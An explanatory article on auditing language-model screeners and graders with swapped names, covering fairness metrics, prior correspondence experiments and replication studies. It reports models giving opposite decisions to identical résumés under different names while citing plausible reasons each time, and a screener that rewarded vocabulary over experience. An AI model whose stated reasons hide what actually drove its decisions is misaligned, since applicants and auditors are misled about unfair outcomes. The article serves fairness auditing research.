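# Do language models follow instructions to ignore a protected attribute?

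## The instruction to ignore race or gender, and how audits with swapped names work

Employers, lenders and schools have begun to use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge job applications, loan requests and student essays. The model returns a yes or a no, or a score. Law or policy usually forbids letting race, gender, age and similar characteristics, called protected attributes, affect such decisions. The simplest safeguard is an ignore instruction, a sentence in the prompt (the text that sets the model its task) telling the model not to let a protected attribute affect its decision. To test whether a model complies, researchers mostly submit matching files under different names and compare the decisions, a method social scientists first used on human employers.

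In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) use a prompt that first tells the model it is "a candidate screening agent" that must decide whether an applicant should get an interview. The prompt then gives the ignore instruction, one version of which asks that race, gender and other demographic characteristics "do not influence this decision". After that, it provides a description of an IT job at Meta, with text from the company's careers page, and a résumé. It ends with a note that there are more than 200 applications for 20 interview slots. In one example, the résumé describes an IT specialist with military experience and a degree in electrical engineering. Karvonen and Marks submitted it once for Tamika Williams (she/her) and once for Todd Baker (he/him), changing only the name, pronouns and matching e-mail address. Anthropic's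 Claude 4 Sonnet recommended an interview for Williams and rejected Baker, giving plausible reasons both times.

One pair of files is weak evidence, because Karvonen and Marks chose it as an illustration and the decision on a file near the cutoff may change for reasons unrelated to the name. There are three separate questions: whether the instruction stops the name from affecting the decision, whether it only stops the model from mentioning race or gender while its decisions still vary with them, and whether an outsider could tell which had happened. A real Todd Baker would have seen one rejection and, at best, one set of reasons. He would never see the model's answer to the other file, which he would need to tell whether his name mattered.

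### How a language model becomes a screener or a grader

A general-purpose model can screen applicants without special training. A developer sends it a request through a programming interface. OpenAI's reference page for its interface, *Create chat completion*, describes the request as a list of messages. A system message (a "developer message" for newer models) holds standing instructions, which the model should follow whatever the user writes. A user message holds the material to judge, as plain text or an attached file. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a system message that instructed the model to act as an HR hiring manager and reply only "yes" or "no". Their user message gave the firm, job title, location and date of a posting, followed by the candidate's profile.

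Grading works the same way, except that the model reads an essay instead of a résumé, applies a rubric instead of a job description, and gives a number instead of a yes or no. Models that screen candidates can also give scores. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), five models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked it in a group of four candidates. Many prompts also ask the model to explain its answer or to reason step by step before answering. This stated reasoning may or may not reflect what drove the decision.

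A yes or a no is a coarse measurement. Two applicants can both receive a yes although the model came close to rejecting one of them. A finer measure exists because a model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, made use of this by writing the start of the model's reply themselves. The reply broke off after "my answer would be" and an opening quotation mark, so that the next token was almost always "yes" or "no"; on average the two words took up more than 99% of the probability. They then rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one:

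p_norm(yes) = p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

and converted the result into log-odds:

log-odds = ln[p_norm(yes) / (1 − p_norm(yes))] = ln[p(yes) / p(no)]

Log-odds of zero mean that yes and no are equally likely, and positive values mean that yes is more likely. A probability of 73% corresponds to log-odds of about 1, 95% to about 2.9 and 99% to about 4.6. Tamkin and colleagues preferred this scale because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. If a model already gives one group a 95% probability of yes, it cannot favor another group by more than five points. Log-odds have no upper limit, but they can make a small practical difference look large. A move from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds and changes the outcome for fewer than one applicant in a hundred.

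In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) had to add together the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", and OpenAI's interface gave them only the 20 most likely tokens. Identical requests to GPT-4.1 also returned noticeably different probabilities, so Christian and Mazor averaged 50 calls for each figure.

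Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, are harder to audit because their log probabilities may be unavailable. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message stating that log probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Some newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't let users switch reasoning off to get around this, according to OpenAI's *model guidance*. Where an interface doesn't provide the probabilities, an auditor has to send the same request n times and use the share of yes answers as an estimate of p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At an even split, the standard error is five percentage points with 100 calls and one point with 2,500. If all 100 answers are yes, the raw log-odds are infinite and the estimate needs a correction.

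### Where the method came from

Ordinary employment data cannot easily show whether employers discriminate, because a gap between two groups might come from differences between applicants that employers see and researchers do not. Some researchers therefore sent pairs of trained actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs. Critics objected that training cannot make two people identical to an employer, and that actors who know a study's purpose may let it affect their behavior. The correspondence test replaces the actors with written applications. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke published an early British example in 1970.

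The best-known American version is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago. They picked first names that were far more common among one racial group on Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names that people failed to place, such as Maurice and Jerome. For most ads, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and in each pair they randomly gave one a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name.

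Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. The gap of 3.2 percentage points means white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, about the same gain as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé helped white-sounding names more, raising their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%, compared with 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names. Employers whose ads said "Equal Opportunity Employer" treated Black-sounding names no more favorably than other employers did, an early hint that a stated commitment to fairness is poor evidence of fair decisions.

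Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to four pairs per job and one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name in each pair. Within 30 days employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Kline and colleagues put the effect of a Black name at 2.1 percentage points, about 9% of the Black contact rate. (Gao and colleagues cite 1.6 points for the same experiment, a figure they describe as adjusted for employer and occupation.)

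Such a difference between two groups' average outcomes is called the group gap, and how two gaps compare depends on the unit. The gap in the earlier experiment is about one and a half times the later one in percentage points, but nearly four times the later one in log-odds (about 0.44 versus 0.12, calculated from the published rates). The ratios differ because employers in the later experiment contacted far more applicants overall. Either unit is valid, but a comparison between two audits has to use the same one for both.

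An average can also hide differences between employers. Kline and colleagues found no significant gap between men and women across the whole sample, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies, and some favored men while others favored women. Similarly, an audit that pools many kinds of job can miss that a model favors men for some jobs and women for others.

Names are an imperfect signal of race, as Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged. An employer may not notice the name, or may not connect it with a race. A distinctive name may also suggest social class, although they found little relation between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it. Audits of models share these weaknesses and often reuse the same names. Gao and colleagues, for example, took their names from the lists in these two experiments.

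### What changes when the subject is a model

A human employer who received the same résumé under two names would grow suspicious, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences across the sample. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications. Both experiments can show that names matter on average, but not that a name determined the outcome of a particular application.

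A model that keeps no memory between requests can be given the same file twice with only the name changed. Two inputs that differ only in the signal of the protected attribute form a counterfactual pair, and a test that compares a model's decisions across such files is a name-substitution audit. Auditors can easily run many of these comparisons. Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs to each of 14 models, so each model judged more than half as many applications as Kline and colleagues sent in their entire experiment. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* describes its design as fully crossed, meaning that the same name-free profiles appear under names that signal each race and gender.

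The auditor can also test what the model would decide without the attribute. People can't reliably judge this about themselves. Christian and Mazor point to research on hindsight bias, in which people who have learned a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it, even when told to set it aside. With human decision-makers, the nearest substitute is to hide the information in advance, as orchestras do when musicians audition behind a screen. With a model, the auditor can hide it just as easily afterward, because a new request contains nothing of the old one. The auditor removes every explicit sign of the attribute from the file, and the model's answer to this blind version is the blind decision. Christian and Mazor wrote 65 scenarios, each with a yes-or-no question about a person, in eight combinations of race and gender, for a total of 520 prompts. They added 65 blind versions that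 mentioned neither attribute and used "they" throughout.

This allows a case-by-case comparison that no human experiment can offer, but answers vary randomly between calls, so a single answer to each version may still mislead. A blind version also does not remove every clue. A college or a dialect can reveal race as effectively as a name does, and such a detail is called a proxy.

Model audits are, however, usually less realistic than audits of employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested real employers who had real vacancies and didn't know they were in an experiment. An audit of a model usually tests a prompt that the researcher wrote. Tamkin and colleagues list this among their limitations, because their prompts described people in a paragraph, while actual users may supply whole résumés or medical records.

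### The kinds of ignore instruction

The wordings in these experiments fall into four main kinds.

| Kind | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid discrimination | "Do not discriminate based on race or gender." | Christian and Mazor |
| Say that it is illegal | "it's illegal to discriminate against applicants based on gender, race, or pregnancy" | Karvonen and Marks |
| Ask the model to ignore the attribute | "Please IGNORE all gender and race information" | Christian and Mazor |
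| Ask it to imagine not knowing | What would the decision have been "if you didn't know the gender or race of the person?" | Christian and Mazor |

These instructions have slightly different meanings. A ban on discrimination doesn't define the word, so a model might interpret it as permitting extra credit for a disadvantaged group. The legal warning that Tamkin and colleagues wrote explicitly rules out discrimination in favor of such groups as well as against them. An instruction to ignore race and gender limits the information the model may use but doesn't specify what the decision should be. Telling the model to imagine that it doesn't know the person's race or gender does specify this. The decision should be the one it would make without that information, and an auditor can check the answer against it.

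In practice, one prompt can combine several kinds of instruction. The prompt that Tamkin and colleagues label "Ignore demographics" attributes the presence of the full profile to a "technical quirk", states that using protected characteristics is not legal, and asks the model to imagine a redacted version. Karvonen and Marks also tried a request to check for hidden assumptions and a three-paragraph statement of fairness principles. Tamkin and colleagues put the instruction after the description of the person, while Karvonen and Marks put it before the job description and the résumé. Christian and Mazor changed more than the instruction when they told the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to ignore race and gender, because they also rewrote the opening of its reply to say that it was "ignoring gender and race".

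## What would count as ignoring the attribute

To test whether a model has ignored race, an auditor needs to define what counts as ignoring it. The auditor could require that Black and white applicants do equally well on average, or that changing the name on a file never changes how the model treats it. The most demanding standard is that the model treats each file as it would have if it had never seen the name. A model can move closer to one of these standards while moving away from another.

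### Three standards and how they are related

Take n résumés and submit each one under a white-sounding name, under a Black-sounding name and in a blind version. For résumé i, let W_i, B_i and Z_i be the log-odds of a yes for the white, Black and blind versions. The weakest standard is that the group gap should be zero:

group gap = (1/n) Σ (B_i − W_i)

The "discrimination score" that Tamkin and colleagues report is a gap of this kind. It compares each group with a 60-year-old white man.

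A stricter standard is that there should be no difference within any counterfactual pair. An auditor can measure this in log-odds, dropping the sign of each difference before averaging, or can simply count the pairs whose decisions differ:

mean within-pair difference = (1/n) Σ |B_i − W_i|

flip rate = (number of pairs with different decisions) / n

The strictest standard is that both versions should get the same answer as the blind version:

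distance from blind = (1/2n) Σ (|W_i − Z_i| + |B_i − Z_i|)

If the distance from blind is zero, both versions of every file get the answer Z_i, so no pair can differ. If no pair differs, there can be no group gap. The same ordering holds for imperfect models:

|group gap| ≤ mean within-pair difference ≤ 2 × distance from blind

The left-hand inequality holds because differences with opposite signs cancel in the gap. The right-hand one follows from the triangle inequality, since the distance from W_i to B_i is at most the distance from W_i to Z_i plus the distance from Z_i to B_i. Neither implication holds in reverse, so a small group gap does not bound the distance from blind.

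The flip rate can understate or overstate a name's effect. If the decision is yes whenever the log-odds are above zero, a name can move an applicant's log-odds from −2.0 to −0.1 without changing the decision. If the model instead samples its answer from its probabilities, flips occur even when the name has no effect, because two calls that each have a 50% chance of yes will disagree half the time.

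### A worked example

The table gives invented log-odds for three applicants, the first of them with and without an ignore instruction.

| Applicant | Blind | White version | Black version | Gap | Distance from blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no instruction | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.2 | +0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1, with instruction | −2.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2, no instruction | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | 0.3 |
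| 3, no instruction | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

Applicant 1 has a 12% chance of a yes, or log-odds of −2.0, when the model can't see a name. Without the instruction, the white-sounding name adds 0.2 to the log-odds and the Black-sounding name adds 0.8. The gap between the two versions is 0.6, and their average distance from the blind result is 0.5. With the instruction, both versions have log-odds of +1.0, a 73% chance of a yes. The gap disappears, but the distance from the blind result grows sixfold to 3.0, and the likely decision changes from no to yes.

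An auditor who looked only at the gap would conclude that the instruction had worked completely. The flip rate would not reveal the problem either, because both versions lean toward no before the instruction and toward yes after it. Christian and Mazor found the same pattern in two real models, where the group gaps shrank but the answers moved further from the blind ones.

The example doesn't show why the answer changed. The instruction might make the model's answers more favorable to everyone, whether or not the prompt includes a name. An auditor can test this by adding the same instruction to the blind version. If that version also gets +1.0, the wording of the prompt caused the shift and the name contributed nothing. If it stays at −2.0, the shift depends on the combination of the name and the instruction. The two results call for different remedies, so an audit should state whether its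 blind version included the instruction.

Applicants 2 and 3 show how an average can mislead. Changing the name reverses the likely decision for both, but in opposite directions, so their group gap is zero even though their mean within-pair difference is 0.6 and their flip rate is 100%. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) object to average criteria because they could be met even if half of the people suffered strong discrimination while the other half benefited from it.

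Whether differences cancel also depends on whether they are measured in log-odds or in probability. Suppose a Black-sounding name raises the log-odds by 0.6 for an applicant at 50% and lowers them by 0.6 for an applicant at 95%. The average gap in log-odds is zero, but the first applicant gains about 15 percentage points and the second loses about 4, so the average gap in probability is more than 5 points in favor of the Black-sounding names. Exact equality within every pair avoids this problem, since equal probabilities are equal on any scale.

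### How a name swap differs from counterfactual fairness

Researchers often describe name swaps as tests of counterfactual fairness. As Kusner and colleagues define it, however, that is a different and more ambitious idea. Let A be the protected attribute, X the other details on file, U the background factors that nobody observes and Ŷ the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with details x and attribute a, every outcome y and every alternative attribute a′,

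P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means the attribute takes the value a′ in an imagined world. To check the condition, the analyst infers the person's background factors from the file, changes the attribute and recalculates everything it influences, and then compares the predictions.

A name swap leaves out the recalculation. When an auditor changes Todd Baker to Tamika Williams, the schools, jobs and address on the résumé stay as they were, although a person of another race and gender might have had different opportunities. Kusner and colleagues accept experiments with random names as interventions on one aspect of race, which they call "race perception". The within-pair standard is closer to what Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call anti-classification. If d is the decision rule and x_u the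 unprotected part of a file x, it requires

d(x) = d(x′) for all x, x′ with x_u = x′_u

A model can pass either test and fail the other, as a car-insurance example from Kusner and colleagues shows. Suppose aggressive driving (U) causes both accidents and a taste for red cars. Members of one group (A = 1) like red cars more than others do but drive no more aggressively. In the simplest version, the taste for red cars is X = A + U and the accident rate equals U. An insurer that ignores A and predicts accidents from X alone will charge members of the group more for the same driving. An insurer that uses both variables can calculate U = X − A and charge equally aggressive drivers the same.

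A name-substitution audit is equivalent to changing A while X stays fixed. The first insurer would pass because its price does not change, even though its prices are not counterfactually fair and overcharge the group. The second insurer's prices are counterfactually fair, but it would fail because its price changes by a full unit.

A practical disadvantage of counterfactual fairness is that someone has to supply the causal model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that users must choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable generally cannot falsify the assumptions in such a model. A name swap answers a narrower question, but an experiment can settle it, and the auditor needs no theory of how race shapes a career because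 the auditor writes both files.

None of the three standards requires demographic parity, meaning equal selection rates across groups of real applicants. A model can treat every matched pair identically and still select one group more often if the groups' actual files differ. Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that it does, while *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that it does not. Kusner and colleagues derived the link only under extra conditions, including that the attribute and the file together determine the relevant background factors.

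### Why a model that says yes to everyone can pass

A model that answers yes to every application has no group gap and no flips. This is a general weakness of rules that demand equal treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that similar people should receive similar outcomes:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how much two people differ in ways relevant to the task, and D measures how much their chances of each outcome differ under the classifier M. Two files that differ only in an irrelevant name are at distance zero, so M must give them identical chances, which is the within-pair standard. A classifier can always satisfy the rule by giving everyone the same chances, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful classifier among those that obey it.

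Comparing a model's decisions with those it makes when the attribute is removed can show whether the instruction causes it to approve everyone, provided that the prompt without the attribute also omits the instruction. The comparison can't detect a model that would approve everyone even without the instruction.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) found a real screener with nearly this fault. Webster tested 13 versions of AI systems on eight platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, through their free consumer services. Each system rated three fictitious résumés from 1 to 100 for a matching job, under 18 names and with the name redacted. On the finance and human-resources résumés, the fast version of Grok gave all six combinations of race and gender the same average rating as the redacted résumé. On the third résumé, a weak application for a senior fraud-prevention job, its averages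 for the six combinations were 0.6 to 4.8 points lower than for the redacted résumé.

Webster then submitted the redacted résumés for the wrong jobs. For the human-resources job, the fast version of ChatGPT gave the matching résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Webster estimated that whether the résumé matched the job accounted for 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings and none of the variation in Grok's.

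In a further test, Webster wrote two résumés for a finance director's job, both describing careers in the service industry. One was well written, and the other was full of financial terms used absurdly, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the first 15 and the second 92, so it did not approve everyone, but it seems to have rewarded vocabulary instead of experience. Webster calls apparent fairness of this kind the "Illusion of Neutrality". The evidence covers three office jobs, one prompt and consumer systems from 2025, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

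An audit can guard against it by including files of known quality and measuring a qualification gap:

qualification gap = (mean log-odds of qualified files) − (mean log-odds of unqualified files)

The gap between more and less qualified applicants should be large, and it should not shrink when the auditor adds the instruction to ignore the attribute. If it shrinks along with the gap between groups, the model may simply have stopped distinguishing between applicants.

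### Which standard fits which purpose

The group gap suits questions about a whole population, such as whether a lender's model approves fewer loans for one group overall. It is also the easiest to estimate, because random errors tend to cancel in an average of signed differences. They do not cancel in an average of absolute differences, so even a model that ignores names will show some within-pair difference if its answers are noisy.

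An applicant who wants to know whether another name would have changed the result needs the within-pair comparison. In the table, the group gap is zero even though applicant 3's Black-sounding name lowers the result by as much as applicant 2's raises it.

The distance from blind best matches an instruction to ignore an attribute, especially one that asks the model to decide as if it didn't know the person's race. It also matters wherever there is a fixed cutoff. Suppose a grader told to ignore gender scores both named versions of an essay two points lower than the unnamed one. Neither named version has an advantage, but both may fail where the unnamed one would have passed.

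The blind decision is only a reference point and may itself be wrong. Removing a name can also have side effects. Webster found that the fast version of Gemini rated the fraud résumé 8 to 24 points lower on average with every group's names than with "Name Redacted" on the name line. The names may have lowered the ratings, or the unusual phrase "Name Redacted" may have raised them, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

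### Whether blindness is the right aim

All three standards assume that the attribute should make no difference. The argument for this is strongest when the attribute has no bearing on the task. A name reveals nothing about whether an applicant can maintain a computer network, so letting it influence the decision can only distort it. Christian and Mazor cite the blindfolded figure of Justice and John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the proposal that people should choose fair rules without knowing their own place in society. Blindness is also easier to audit, because an auditor can test for it without first deciding which unequal treatment is justified. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that American law treats government decisions based explicitly on race or gender as presumptively suspect.

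Corbett-Davies and Goel nevertheless argue that blindness can itself be unfair. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending without using their gender. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than half of the women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who applied one cutoff to everyone would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate tools for men and women, a practice its Supreme Court upheld in 2016. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using gender where it helps, and then treat people with similar risks alike. In the expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that limiting the influence of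 protected attributes typically produces policies that are worse than some available alternative on every goal considered.

The argument depends on the attribute adding information that the rest of the file lacks. Gender added information about the risk of reoffending, but that doesn't show that a name adds information about job performance.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, make a similar case about language models. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. One of these, by Tamkin and colleagues, includes a decision about whether to go on a date, where it is odd to require indifference to age and gender. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups. One question concerns a clothing store that bans headwear. A model that ignored religion would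 get it wrong, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religion. The store may therefore refuse to let a job candidate wear a baseball cap but not a hijab.

Wang and colleagues also tested three of the larger models with four prompts that call for unbiased answers, including the legal warning from Tamkin and colleagues. In nearly every case the models became worse at recognizing differences that matter. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to distinguish between groups even where they shouldn't.

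Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) infer in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can often recognize relevant differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, first decide whether a situation justified treating groups differently and only then answer the question. They tested this on four sets of questions, and models recognized relevant differences best with this approach in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

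Some of the "correct" answers in these studies are contestable. One set of questions is based on the assumption that groups underrepresented in a desirable occupation should be actively recruited, and Wang and colleagues accept that users may prefer other values. Most of the questions also compare groups in general, whereas a screening audit compares two copies of one person's file. The results are therefore weak evidence against telling a model to ignore the attribute when it ranks applicants on their experience. They are stronger evidence against a blanket ignore instruction in a system that also handles requests where the attribute matters, such as religious accommodation. For those requests, an auditor has to decide the right answer in advance and test the model against it, because fairness may require treating the two copies differently.

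## Building a name-substitution audit that can detect a failure

When an audit finds no difference between groups, either the model ignored the names or the audit could not have detected their effect. An auditor testing whether an instruction to ignore a protected attribute worked has to rule out the second explanation first, because an audit that misses a gap without the instruction will also miss it with the instruction.

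### Choosing the names

Auditors can start from lists of names that people have rated. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, published ratings of the race that people associate with 1,000 first names and 21 last names. They also had people rate 336 of the first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. These ratings varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender. An auditor who uses only one name per group therefore can't tell whether a model responded to the group or to something particular about that name.

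Using several names per group reduces this problem, but adding more résumés under the same names does not. Suppose individual names shift a model's scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, for reasons unrelated to the group. With k names in each of two groups, these shifts alone give the group gap a standard error of √(2/k) points. That is 1.4 points with one name per group, 0.6 with five and 0.3 with 20. Actual names may differ much less. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 full names from the Elder and Hayes ratings, five for each combination of race and gender. The effects of individual names had a standard deviation of only 0.004, on a scale where outcomes have a standard deviation of 1.

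Names also signal more than race and gender. First names go in and out of fashion, so they suggest a person's age. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) bases the claim in its title on five studies run on survey platforms. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their audit. The volunteers assigned every name to the intended race, but 56% of their ratings of Black names indicated lower social status, compared with none for white names. They also took Hispanic names to belong to foreign-born people 95% of the time. Ten volunteers recruited by the researchers are a weak sample, but the differences are large.

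*An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) defends the method and states its assumption that people respond to the race a name suggests and not to some other factor. If the assumption fails, a gap in outcomes still shows that the name affected the decision, and the applicant is no better off for having lost out because of class rather than race. But the distinction matters when testing an instruction to ignore race, because a model might follow it and still mark down a name that suggests poverty.

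A control group of names can separate some of these explanations. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, compared surnames of the Chilean elite with common surnames and with rare surnames that have no particular status. If a model favored elite surnames over common ones only because they were unusual, it should have favored the rare ones too.

### Checking that the model reads the signal

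A model may not infer a person's race from a name that people associate with that race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested three models on 14.8 million prompts in which users asked for medical, salary or legal advice. They also asked each model to infer the user's race from the same prompts. When a stored note gave the user a first name typical of Black Americans, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the list of names. When the note stated that the user was Black, the figure was 99.3%. If such a model treats two names alike, it may have ignored race, or it may not have inferred race from the names at all.

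Morla and colleagues got much better results when they gave four models each full name by itself. The models identified the intended race every time. The tasks differed in several ways, including the presence of a surname, but the contrast suggests that a model can be able to identify the race a name implies without inferring it in a longer prompt about something else. An auditor should therefore run this check on the actual audit prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran list as a limitation that they did not check whether their models interpreted the names as intended.

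Asking a model to identify a user's race is not a conclusive test of a signal either. The open model OLMo-2 never identified users as Black from African American English, yet its answers showed larger disparities in response to this dialect than those of the other two models. Tonneau and colleagues also found that in eight of nine combinations of task and model, at least two signals of race indicated bias in clearly opposite directions. They recommend using several signals and reporting the results for each separately.

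A model may also recognize the signal in a name without using it. Abdullah X asked eight models to divide 100 percentage points among possible levels of university prestige or types of school, given only a surname. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned 62 points more to the high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones. But in decisions about otherwise identical applicants, it gave the two groups practically equal scores. Running this kind of check alongside the audit shows whether an absence of bias in the decisions came from a failure to recognize the signal.

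### Choosing the files and the format

A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the file is close enough to the cutoff. Morla and colleagues wrote strong, weak and borderline candidates for their hiring test. Anthropic's Claude Haiku advanced 99.3% of the strong candidates, 0.2% of the weak ones and 50.7% of the borderline ones, so a name could change many decisions only in the borderline group. The same model approved 93.8% of the borderline loan applications. Whether a file is borderline depends on the model, so an auditor has to test the files on that model before running the audit.

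Ratings, like log-odds, can reveal a shift too small to change the decision. A ranking resembles what an employer does with 200 applicants and 20 interview slots, but it is also affected by things unrelated to the applicants, most obviously the order of the list. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model, fine-tuned on lists of résumés, that performed best when the right candidate was listed first. Much of this advantage came from the label "A", which the first candidate always had. Auditors who shuffle the candidates should therefore also shuffle the labels.

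The format may even determine which group appears to benefit. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in a group. In the single ratings, Black names received 0.09 points more than white names, Hispanic names 0.06 more and Asian names 0.05 more. In the rankings, Asian names came 0.067 positions behind white names. Hispanic names came 0.044 positions behind, but the 95% confidence interval just included zero, and Black names showed no effect. The reversal is clear only for Asian names, and all the differences are small.

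### An attempt to reproduce the reversal

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and the open models Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They took 12 name-free profiles for each field from AgentFairBench and combined each profile with all 40 names. Before collecting data, they planned 36 comparisons. For each of the three fields and three formats, they would compare Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and female names with male ones.

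Even with no real differences, about two of 36 comparisons should reach the usual 5% significance level by chance. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after the correction. The ratings came closest to showing an effect, with Black names scoring 0.047 points higher than white names in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending. Both differences were about half the size of the one Lukk had found, and both intervals excluded zero before the correction.

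Their main test, fixed in advance, was whether the difference between Black and white names in hiring changed from rating to ranking. The change was 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval, from −0.15 to 0.17, includes a reversal as large as the published one, so the result cannot show that there was no reversal.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added equivalence tests, which test whether an effect is smaller than a limit fixed in advance, rather than whether it differs from zero. An equivalence test succeeds only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the limit in both directions. They used Lukk's published effects as the limits.

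| Black versus white names in hiring | Limit | Largest effect compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, in points | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Ranking, in positions | 0.067 | 0.052 |

Both tests succeeded, the first only narrowly. Vohra and Ravikiran commissioned 3,000 extra requests for the ranking test after seeing that the original sample was too small. Ratings in lending and triage also rule out an advantage for Black names as large as Lukk's. The rankings in those two fields are inconclusive because the smallest effects they could reliably detect, 0.132 and 0.232 positions, were well above the limit.

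The study rules out a noticeable ranking penalty for Black names in hiring, but Lukk found no such penalty either. The test compares Black names with white ones, although its limit of 0.067 positions comes from Lukk's result for Asian names. For Asian names, the interval for a change between formats runs from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations, so the study leaves open whether the reversal that Lukk found for those names occurs in hiring.

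Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. The effects were in the same direction as before, although both intervals included zero. This is weak evidence that something about the charity appeals produces the reversal, but the ranking tasks also differed. Lukk asked the models to order the appeals, while Vohra and Ravikiran expressly permitted ties.

Candidate order did have a detectable effect. Those listed first gained 0.11 positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest difference between groups in the rankings, but the data are too imprecise to show that order matters more than names. An auditor can keep order from distorting the comparison by putting each group in each position equally often, but an employer who sends the model a single list still gives the first applicant an advantage.

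A side experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran shows how easily an audit can create a false result. They reworded the rating instruction and ran it on a subset of the applications. Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower than white names, but the schedule that assigned names had accidentally given Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. Any audit that uses only some of the possible combinations of names and applications needs this check.

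### When the model recognizes the test

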